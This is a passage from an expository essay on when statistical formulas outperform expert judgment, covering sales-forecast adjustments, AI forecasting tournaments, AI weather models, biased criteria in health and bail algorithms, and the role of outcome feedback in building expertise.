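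Meehl thought a therapist's guesses during therapy could be useful even if most were wrong. Katsikopoulos and colleagues quote his argument that a therapist can try one idea after another with the patient, and that the discarded ones do little harm beyond wasting time. Someone making a single forecast can't do this, because each bad idea that affects the forecast makes it less accurate.

### Do experts find real exceptions?

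In the few experiments that Dawes and colleagues knew of, people who were given a formula's answer and allowed to depart from it did worse than the formula. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of two baseball players had won an award, and correctly told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it.

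These experiments gave people few chances to learn a decisive fact that the rule left out. Companies that forecast sales are a better place to look for broken legs. Their software predicts next month's demand for each product from past sales, and then managers meet to adjust the forecasts. The managers may know about a planned promotion or a large order, facts that someone can check and that may have a big effect on sales.

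Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. The adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones. An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives detailed figures for three manufacturers and a retailer:

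| Adjustments | In the right direction, percent | Median error before, percent | Median error after, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 66 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 72 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Retailer, upward | 49 | 21.2 | 43.2 |
| Retailer, downward | 80 | 25.0 | 20.9 |

When the retailer's managers raised a forecast, they were wrong about the direction half the time, and the typical error doubled. Even an adjustment in the right direction increases the error if actual sales are closer to the old forecast than to the new one. At the manufacturers, 32 percent of the upward adjustments were in the right direction but too large. A few very bad ones also raised the average error for upward adjustments from 29 to 40 percent, although the median error fell.

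The managers seem to have had useful information, because their larger adjustments were in the right direction more often. At the manufacturers, 74 percent of the larger upward adjustments were in the right direction, compared with 55 percent of the smaller ones. Fildes and colleagues assume that managers made large changes only when they trusted their information. Small changes need less evidence to be worthwhile, but the managers apparently often made them with hardly any. The food manufacturer adjusted 92 percent of its forecasts, and it is hard to believe that nearly every product was an exception every month.

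Some of the successful adjustments may only have corrected for a poor formula. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than both the software's forecasts and the managers' adjusted ones. Lowering a forecast that is regularly too high improves accuracy without requiring any special knowledge about the product. So the study shows that experts can improve on a formula when they have important new facts, but not how many of the improvements came from such facts.

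Meehl suggested recording how confident the clinician was and how often such judgments proved right. This would help with the patient whose pattern appears in only three files. There may never be enough patients with that pattern to calculate a success rate, but the clinic can calculate one from all the exceptions the same clinician has claimed, however different the patients. If a clinician overrode the formula 45 times and was right 30 times, that would be good evidence that the clinician's reversals are right more than half the time. If only the confident reversals passed this test, the clinic could allow those and follow the formula in other cases.

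### Language models and one-off events

Forecasting tournaments use the same idea. The events may have little in common, but every forecaster answers many questions, so the organisers can compare their average scores. In recent tournaments, AI systems built on large language models have predicted one-off events about as well as very good human forecasters, although nobody gave them a table of similar cases.

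One of the main comparisons is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some of its questions come from databases of things like share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar websites. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers the better test because many concern new and unusual events.

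However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, points out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. It also questions whether the AI systems think independently, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable.

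Market prices are hard to beat. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compared leading AI methods on 400 past ForecastBench questions with a baseline that used no language model, only the crowd's estimate for market questions and a rate from past data for the others. Only one method, the paper's own, was significantly more accurate overall than the baseline. It scored 71.0, compared with 70.9 for the median superforecaster. Epoch AI explains that on this scale, 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

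From January to April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same 99 questions. The bots did not see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team did worse, with an average score of −1.25 relative to the professionals, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance. In a similar tournament in 2025, the bots' average was −20.03. But nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026.

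Then, in September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the people who enter this contest are not necessarily the world's best. The two Metaculus results and ForecastBench each have a different weakness, but together they make it hard to argue that top human forecasters still have a large lead on such questions.

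These systems still use similar cases. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that AI can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical rates, because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For instance, it can look up how often similar bills have passed, then adjust for what is different this time. Metaculus also tells its own bots, in their instructions, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

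Language models have changed how a forecaster gets similar cases. Burgess had to sort his files before he could score anyone, whereas a language model can look for a new comparison group for each question, choosing which past events belong in it. It may choose poorly for any one question, but the tournament can still measure whether its forecasts are good on average.

The evidence covers only questions the organisers can score. Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, which has a fixed answer that would be known within a few months. The Cup also covers about four months. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI company, told the Hindustan Times that people probably still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that AI systems have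 not yet demonstrated skill on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, the AI systems did significantly worse on them.

### Weather outside the records

Weather forecasting is a harder test of prediction without similar past cases. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while traditional models calculate future weather from the laws of physics. Both are formulas, so comparing them doesn't test expert judgment. But a model that has learned only from past storms might fail on a storm unlike any of them, whereas physical laws can still apply, much as common knowledge about broken legs applied to the professor.

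Work from 2025 gave some reason to expect this. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested the AI model Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than traditional models overall, but did worse on the rare ones that turned suddenly. Sun and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI models could predict "gray swan" cyclones outside the range of their training data. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines a gray swan as a plausible extreme event that nobody has observed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper by Sun and colleagues among the studies that raised concerns about whether AI models can forecast conditions poorly represented in their training data.

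Newer results show that some of the apparent failure came from the kind of forecast the models made. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, explain that many AI models give a single forecast that estimates the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the average is 39, so the model will not predict that a 41-degree record will be broken, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible outcome, so it may reach 42.

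They therefore compared systems that produce many possible outcomes. Between 39 and 45 percent of the record temperatures in 2022 were higher than every forecast in the leading physics-based set. For two AI systems, the share was 9 to 21 percent. The AI systems also gave better probabilities of a record, even after a statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts.

But Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value for that location, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017, so a record in London might be a common temperature in Madrid. An AI model trained on weather from the whole world has many such days in its training data. Its success may come from using similar cases from other places, so it doesn't show that the model could predict heat beyond anything in that data.

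The strongest winds in cyclones remain a problem for the AI models. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the best one, FGN, predicted storm locations better than the leading physics-based system for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately. The historical data used to train the AI models also understate these winds, so the cause may be bad records as well as the rarity of extreme storms. The study included every storm whose winds reached at least 64 knots, and most such storms probably resemble others in the training data. Its averages therefore don't show how the models would do with a storm stronger than any in that data.

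## A fixed and measurable criterion

A comparison of forecasters is only as good as the criterion used to score them. If official records understate a storm's peak winds, a forecaster who predicts the true wind speed will score worse than one who predicts the recorded figure. Kahneman and Klein list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the conditions for building and using a formula. A criterion is reliable if measuring it again gives nearly the same result, and measurable if someone can record it as a number or a category.

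In the classic comparisons, the formula and the expert also had to predict from the same short list of possible outcomes and be scored by the same method against the same record of what happened. Burgess's criterion, parole violation, easily met these requirements.

In his 1957 article, Meehl remarked that some problems have no formula because they are too open-ended, and gave dream analysis as an example. A therapist has no fixed list of interpretations to pick from. Someone has to think of an interpretation before anyone can estimate how likely it is, and a table of past cases can't include one that nobody has thought of before. It is also unclear what would prove an interpretation right, since one therapist might accept the patient's agreement as evidence and another might not.

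But the result of open-ended thinking can sometimes be scored. Recht quotes Meehl's point that once a clinician has "a formulable sort of guess", others can check it statistically. If the therapist concludes from the dream that the patient will soon leave her husband, someone can record that forecast and count how often the therapist's forecasts come true. This would show how accurate the forecasts are, but not whether the interpretation helped the patient.

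Firefighting falls somewhere in between. Kahneman and Klein explain that fire captains' colleagues judge them by whether they put the fire out and by other measures, such as how much damage it did first. No agreed number combines these. Colleagues can still tell excellent captains from mediocre ones, and captains can become skilled without a single score by watching how fires respond. But without such a score, it is hard to fit a formula to captains' results or to show that a formula would do better than a captain.

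### Supervisors' ratings

Employers want to predict how well applicants will do the job, but they have to choose something to measure. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call what the decision-maker cares about the "construct" and what the formula predicts the "target variable". Their examples of target variables in hiring are a sales representative's number of sales, whether a flight attendant stays a year, and clients' ratings of a tutor. They note that ratings of job performance are often subjective and that students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased.

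Suppose that a supervisor's ratings contain only random error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between employees, and the effect on a forecaster's measured accuracy is

measured correlation = correlation with true performance × √reliability

In a hypothetical case, a formula's forecasts correlate .50 with employees' true performance, an interviewer's forecasts correlate .30, and the ratings used to measure performance have a reliability of .49. The measured correlations are then .35 and .21. The formula's lead shrinks from .20 to .14, and a researcher would need more than twice as many employees to distinguish it from chance. Random error in the criterion therefore lowers the measured accuracy of both forecasters and makes a real difference between them harder to detect.

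The employer can reduce random error by collecting more ratings. If two supervisors rate each employee independently, the average of their ratings has a reliability of about .66, and the formula's measured correlation rises to .41.

A bias that the supervisors share is more serious, because averaging doesn't remove it and it can change whether the expert or the formula wins. If supervisors favour employees who went to the same sort of school as they did, an interviewer with the same preference will predict their ratings better than a fair-minded one. So will a formula fitted to the ratings, because it will give candidates from those schools higher scores. Either could win the comparison without choosing better employees.

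### Health costs in place of health needs

US health systems use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program. The program scored about 70 million patients a year, according to slides on the study in SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*. It was meant to find people who were going to get sick, but it predicted their future health care costs.

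The slides report that the algorithm predicted costs accurately. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more active chronic conditions and more signs that their illnesses were not under control. This was because health systems spend less on Black patients, who have less access to care. If two people are equally ill but one can't easily get to a clinic, that person will probably cost less, so an accurate forecast of costs will put them lower on the list for help.

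*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would make 46.5 percent of the patients getting extra help Black, up from 17.7 percent.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions a patient would need to manage. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 percent. Changing what the program predicted produced the improvement, which suggests that most of the bias came from the criterion.

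A criterion like this could also spoil a comparison between a formula and an expert. Doctors who were good at recognising illness might have lost to the program if researchers had scored both by cost. The new target also has a flaw, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

Researchers could detect this problem because the records contained patients' health as well as their costs. Such a check is seldom possible in criminal justice. Wang and colleagues point out that courts want to know who will commit a crime, but crime is not directly observable, so formulas usually predict arrests or crime reports instead. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant is more likely to be arrested than a white defendant who behaves the same way, and a formula that predicts arrests perfectly will give the Black defendant a higher score.

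### Bail decisions in New York

A criterion can be accurate and still leave out one of the decision-maker's goals. Bail hearings are useful for studying this because the law gives them a narrow purpose. A judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and is not supposed to consider guilt. New York judges are meant to consider only whether the defendant will come back to court.

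Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 74 percent of them, and 15 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm that combines many decision trees to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They left out race and tested the algorithm on cases not used in training. The paper calls missed court dates in New York "crime", so its main results are less about public safety than that word may suggest.

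The algorithm and the judges often disagreed. Judges released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear in court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or recognized it and still thought jail was unjustified.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to distinguish between these explanations. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. If judges ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm does, a slightly stricter judge would jail everyone a more lenient judge would, plus the next riskiest defendants. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have found all the people they jailed beyond the most lenient fifth's total among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.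 A general preference for leniency can't explain this pattern.

Any such comparison has to deal with outcomes that nobody can see, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Their first solution was to start with defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are known, and work out which of them to jail as well. The results, relative to the most lenient fifth of judges, were:

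| Who chooses the additional detainees | Increase in jailing rate, percentage points | Fall in missed court dates, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 13.0 | 18.7 |
| Algorithm, for the same fall in missed dates | 6.3 | 18.7 |
| Algorithm, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 | 32.9 |

A second simulation ranked all the defendants again and released some people the judges had jailed. The researchers estimated whether these people would have missed court by looking at released defendants with similar records. If 20 percent of released defendants with a certain record missed court, the researchers assumed that about 20 percent of jailed defendants with that record would have too. Under that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42 percent without more missed dates.

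These larger figures are less certain. A judge may have jailed a man because he said in court that he would flee, a statement that doesn't appear in his record. An estimate based on released men with similar records would understate his risk. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges had noticed. But the comparison in the table is better evidence because it doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

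The researchers also considered whether the algorithm worsened other outcomes judges might care about, such as racial inequality, or violence, which might worry them more than missed court dates. The algorithm could reduce missed court dates and jailing while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Although it had been trained only on missed court dates, its choices reduced every other category of crime, including the most serious violent crimes. An algorithm trained to predict murder, rape and robbery directly could have cut those crimes by 57 percent without jailing more people.

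National data gave similar results. In most of the states covered, judges are asked to consider new crimes as well as missed court dates, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict either. Among 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, using its predictions could have reduced these outcomes by 19 percent at the same release rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not think this approach would work for sentencing, even though judges also consider the risk of reoffending when they sentence. A sentence also serves deterrence and retribution, and it may reflect the offender's remorse, none of which is in the data. They write that it would be "foolish" to conclude from good forecasts of reoffending that an algorithm could improve sentences.

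They criticise earlier comparisons of formulas and experts on the same grounds, arguing that those studies largely ignored missing outcomes and sometimes ignored the expert's other aims. The first objection applies to much research on hiring, because an employer normally has performance records only for the people it hired. A formula that predicts their performance well may do worse on the applicants interviewers rejected.

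Even the bail study leaves out how much detention harms each defendant. Its main results count how many people are in jail, so each detention has the same weight. But a few weeks in jail may cause one defendant to lose a job and have very little effect on another. A judge who considered this might release a riskier defendant instead of a safer one and look inconsistent in the data. New York law doesn't list this harm among the factors judges should consider, so whether that choice counts as a mistake depends on whose aims the comparison is supposed to serve.

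### When a second aim changes the winner

A hypothetical company can hire salespeople using a formula fitted to first-year sales or let its managers choose. Of the formula's hires, 70 percent meet their sales target, compared with 60 percent of the managers' hires. But the managers also look for people who will be honest with customers, and their hires do better on a second measure: 65 percent keep most of their customers for another year, compared with 50 percent of the formula's hires.

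If the company gives the second aim a weight of *w* and sales the remaining 1 − *w*, the overall scores are:

formula: 70(1 − *w*) + 50*w* = 70 − 20*w*

managers: 60(1 − *w*) + 65*w* = 60 + 5*w*

The two are equal when 25*w* is 10, so the order flips at a weight of 0.40.

| Weight on keeping customers | Formula | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 66 | 61 |
| 0.40 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.60 | 58 | 63 |
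| 1 | 50 | 65 |

More generally, if the formula leads by *a* points on the first aim and the expert leads by *b* points on the second, the expert comes out ahead overall only when the second aim's weight exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). A large lead on the measured outcome is therefore hard to reverse unless the expert has an even larger lead on the other aim. If the formula leads on both aims, it wins under any weighting. Kleinberg and colleagues rely on this when they check other crimes. Because the algorithm did better in every category, they did not need to know how judges weigh a missed hearing against a robbery.

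The managers' advantage at high weights also depends on the formula leaving out customer retention. Once the company records how many customers each employee keeps, it can fit a new formula to the weighted total. Suppose the people selected with the new formula score 66 on sales and 62 on customers. With a weight of 0.40 on customers, their total is 64.4, again higher than the total for the managers' choices. The example therefore supports using human judgment when the formula omits an important aim, and it also gives the company a reason to start measuring that aim.

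But if nobody measures the second aim, *b* is unknown. The managers can say that they choose better colleagues, and they may be right, but the company can't tell whether they are 15 points ahead or behind.

### The dispute over measurable targets

Wang and colleagues think that turning a decision into a forecast often does harm, apart from any inaccuracy in the forecast. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. From a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight important uses, including predicting whether defendants will reoffend and whether borrowers will repay. They found at least partial evidence that all seven of their objections applied to all eight uses.

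One of these objections is that a forecast favours some actions over others. If a court has a score for a defendant's risk of not returning, the obvious use is to jail people with high scores. Wang and colleagues argue that courts then neglect other ways of getting people to appear. A court might, for instance, remind defendants of the date or help them with transport. The percentage of correct forecasts would not reveal these options.

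Even when the action is meant to help, the people at greatest risk may not benefit most from it. Wang and colleagues describe a student likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city. Extra support would do little for this student but might prevent another, who is struggling with the work, from leaving. A formula that predicts only who will leave can give both students the same score.

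Recht similarly objects that forcing every decision into a simple statistical form "narrows the possibilities of the world we inhabit", and says that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes. He adds that the effect on the individual matters more to that person than the average effect.

Defenders of prediction reply that the older methods have vague aims that nobody tests, an argument Wang and colleagues summarise, drawing on work by Johnson and Zhang. Officials who write the rules for a welfare programme may agree only that it should help "deserving" people. They choose categories that seem relevant, perhaps adding some that an interest group favours, and nobody checks whether the rules help the people they were meant for. A judge or interviewer who relies on intuition doesn't have to state an aim even this clearly. A formula at least has a target that outsiders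 can inspect and criticise, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

Recht notes that Burgess was arguing for a more liberal parole system and thought a parole score could be fairer and less political than officials' discretion. Officials in the state had been selling paroles, so it was dangerous to leave the aim of parole decisions unstated.

Kahneman and Klein give personal loans as a case where replacing expert judgment with algorithms worked. Lenders want to know whether a borrower will repay, and they eventually find out. Algorithms have largely taken over from loan officers, and Kahneman and Klein say decisions are now faster, cheaper and less subject to improper influence from race or gender. Wang and colleagues raise two problems even in this case. A lender that charges a borrower more because of a poor forecast may make default more likely, and it never learns whether the people it turned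 down would have repaid. But both problems also existed when loan officers made the decisions, so they don't show that the officers were better.

Critics show that a measurable target can misrepresent what people want, and Obermeyer's study is strong evidence that this happens on a large scale. But an expert using discretion won't necessarily serve the aim that the target misses. For example, a doctor may care about patients' health and still overlook those who seldom come to the clinic.

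The defenders' argument also has a gap. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to the judges' own release decisions and found that it did much better than the judges, just as Goldberg's models of psychologists had outperformed the psychologists. They conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual policy was noise. But they tested this against defendants' later conduct. If a judge released a man so that he could keep his job, that decision would look like noise in a test that measures only missed court dates. Such a test can't show whether an aim is useful if nobody has recorded it.

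A court could still look for evidence that its judges share an unstated aim by giving several of them the same files to decide separately. If they all gave weight to defendants' jobs, for example, they should tend to depart from the formula in the same cases and in the same direction. Agreement would not prove that the aim was good, since judges can share a prejudice. But if their departures had nothing in common, it would be hard to believe that they were pursuing the same aim.

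## Outcome feedback: who needs it, and how fast

Lenders eventually find out whether a borrower repaid. A five-year wait hardly matters to someone fitting a formula to old loans, because the application and the result are both on file. But a loan officer who wants to learn from the result may have forgotten the borrower by then.

Kahneman and Klein say that people need prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal" to develop skilled intuition. Their conditions for building a formula include a measurable criterion and a body of similar cases, but the outcomes do not have to arrive quickly.

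Suppose a parole officer makes five forecasts a week, or 250 a year, and each outcome is known two years later. The officer will have made 500 more forecasts before finding out whether the first was right. To learn from that outcome, the officer must remember what the parolee was like, what the forecast was and the reasons for it. A clerk building a formula only has to match the parolee's case record to the record of the outcome.

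Delay is a disadvantage for the formula too. All the outcomes known today are for men released at least two years ago, so a formula fitted to them describes relations that are at least two years old. If those relations are stable, the delay only postpones the first formula.

Grove and colleagues suggest that clinicians did worse than statistical prediction so often in their review partly because they got poor feedback. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the count of wins and losses how much of the gap poor feedback explains.

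### How feedback makes a person skilled

Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and that memory provides the answer. Intuition works only if the environment contains valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them.

In 1986 Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies make decisions under time pressure. They expected the commanders to compare two options, but most thought of only one. Commanders recognised the type of fire from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, thought of a plausible action and pictured carrying it out. If it seemed to work, they went ahead; otherwise they changed it or moved on to the next idea.

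The neonatal nurses who could spot infections before blood tests detected them could not at first explain how they did it. Interviewers had to take them through particular incidents to find the cues. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on experience with adult patients could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and then wrote a training programme for new nurses.

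Such a programme means new nurses don't have to learn every sign through their own mistakes. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call this collective learning and give the example that most people know which mushrooms are poisonous without having eaten one. Medical students also start from the results of past studies and then practise on patients. But a profession can pass on errors if nobody tests its beliefs, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries.

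Practice also has to be difficult enough, because someone who spends their practice hours beating beginners will stop improving. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, although Larrick and Feiler mention players who became grandmasters in about 3,000.

A skilled person may still predict less accurately than a formula. An experienced clinician, for example, can do better than a novice but worse than a weighted sum. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers who study successful experts usually compare them with their colleagues, whereas researchers in Meehl's tradition compare experts with the best available formula.

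Klein and Kahneman also disagree about how far to trust people whose work only partly meets their conditions. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein says most business decisions have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman is wary of intuition unless the expert has dealt with the same kind of problem many times, as a surgeon has. For a decision like buying another company, Kahneman's caution fits their shared theory better, because few executives make enough acquisitions to learn much from the results.

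### Shanteau's occupations

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different ones. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology. Cognitive psychologists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. His review sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed:

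| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Mixed | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

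The poor performers include many of the experts whom researchers have compared with formulas. Psychologists, admissions officers and personnel selectors often appear in the reviews by Grove, Kuncel and their colleagues. Researchers have therefore tested formulas mostly in fields where experts have trouble becoming skilled, and a similar review of grain inspectors and test pilots might have found different results.

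Shanteau also listed the task features that tend to go with good expert performance: experts judge things rather than behaviour, the task repeats and breaks down into parts, the outcome is predictable, and feedback is available. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use task characteristics to explain why skill differs between fields.

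It is hard to use these lists as evidence about feedback because the features tend to occur together. A psychiatrist who forecasts a patient's behaviour has a changeable subject, weak cues and little feedback, so comparing psychiatrists with grain inspectors can't show which of these matters most.

The mixed occupations are more informative, because the same people are skilled at one task and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing money owed to a company but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

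Feedback can differ just as much within one job. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark but may never find out how the patient is doing five years later. According to Kahneman and Klein, success with short-term judgments can make such professionals overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. An employer deciding whether to trust a forecast should therefore ask how often the forecaster has learned the results of similar ones.

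### Feedback that misleads

People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback even when it is fast and clear. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such settings "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and many of those patients did fall ill because he had infected them.

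A formula fitted to the ward's records would have had the same problem. It would have predicted typhoid accurately from whether this doctor had examined the patient, as long as he carried on as before, but the hospital would have learned nothing about how to recognise the disease. To find the cause, somebody would have had to change what the doctor did, for instance by making him wash his hands before examining half of the patients.

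A more common problem is missing outcomes, which leave gaps in hiring and bail records. Larrick and Feiler note that these gaps make it hard for managers to tell whether the cues they use in hiring are any good. A manager who hires only graduates of famous universities can have a long run of good employees without learning whether the university mattered, because the manager never sees how other applicants would have done.

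Larrick and Feiler also describe research on shops that run out of stock. A manager with goods left over knows exactly what demand was, but one who sells out knows only that it was higher than the stock. In experiments, people who ordered stock based on this kind of feedback came to underestimate demand, even when they understood supply chains and had an incentive to be accurate.

Suppose, for example, that customers want 80 units in half of the months and 120 in the other half, so average demand is 100. A manager who stocks 100 sells 80 in slow months and 100 in busy ones, an average of 90. If the manager takes this as the level of demand and orders 90 from then on, average sales fall to 85. As the manager keeps correcting in this way, orders drift towards 80, so more months of the same feedback make the estimate worse. The manager could avoid this by recording which months sold out, or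 by occasionally ordering far too much.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, define the idea more generally. People acquire information in one setting and apply it in another. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely and wicked if it does not. In these terms, the sales figures are misleading because they come from a setting where stock limits sales, while the manager wants to know what customers would buy without that limit.

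### Predicting reoffending with and without feedback

Unlike comparisons of occupations, experiments can vary feedback while keeping the task the same. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, recruited people online to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of a defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and learned after every answer whether it was right.

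The average participant was right about 62 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67 percent of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, was right 65 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A formula with only two cues, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

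But the participants had an advantage no judge has, because they received in seconds an answer that takes two years to arrive in real life. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. In the three other data sets they examined, however, algorithms beat people, and the gap was particularly large when participants received no immediate feedback. Algorithms also did better when both had more risk factors to work with.

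Feedback may improve accuracy in such an experiment without teaching participants to recognise which defendants will reoffend. For example, if 10 percent of defendants reoffend and a participant predicts reoffending for 40 percent, chosen at random, the participant will be right 58 percent of the time. If feedback shows that reoffending is rare and the participant then predicts it for only 10 percent, still at random, accuracy rises to 82 percent. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right 90 percent of the time.

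So feedback might help partly by teaching people the base rate, which a court could simply tell its judges. The result on larger sets of risk factors fits the lens model studies, in which people found it harder to weight many cues than a few. But both experiments tested lay people over a few dozen cases, so they provide little evidence about what a judge could learn from fast feedback over 20 years.

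### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have had that kind of practice. Larrick and Feiler report a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which it rained 90 percent of the time when forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also close to perfectly calibrated. In many other studies, people who say they are 90 percent sure of something are right only about 70 percent of the time.

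Larrick and Feiler attribute weather forecasters' success to both feedback and predictability. The forecasters learn within 24 hours whether it rained, by the same definition every time, and they make new forecasts daily for years. The political experts in Tetlock's study waited much longer for outcomes that were easier to dispute. The weather forecasters also had good cues, weather models, and historical records, so practice alone doesn't explain their success.

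Good calibration alone would not make the forecasts useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The 90 percent forecasts are more impressive because the forecasters picked out days when rain was very likely.

Accurate feedback also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet Kahneman and Klein recall that he still felt sure he understood each new candidate. Although the statistics were enough to show the army that its method did not work, they didn't show assessors which impressions of which candidates had been wrong, and there may have been no good cues to find.

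### How many outcomes an observer needs

An organisation that wants to know whether its formula or its expert is better also needs outcomes, often more of them than it needed to build the formula. Suppose one method is right in a share *p*₁ of cases and the other in a share *p*₂, and each makes predictions about its own random sample. The number of cases needed for each method is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

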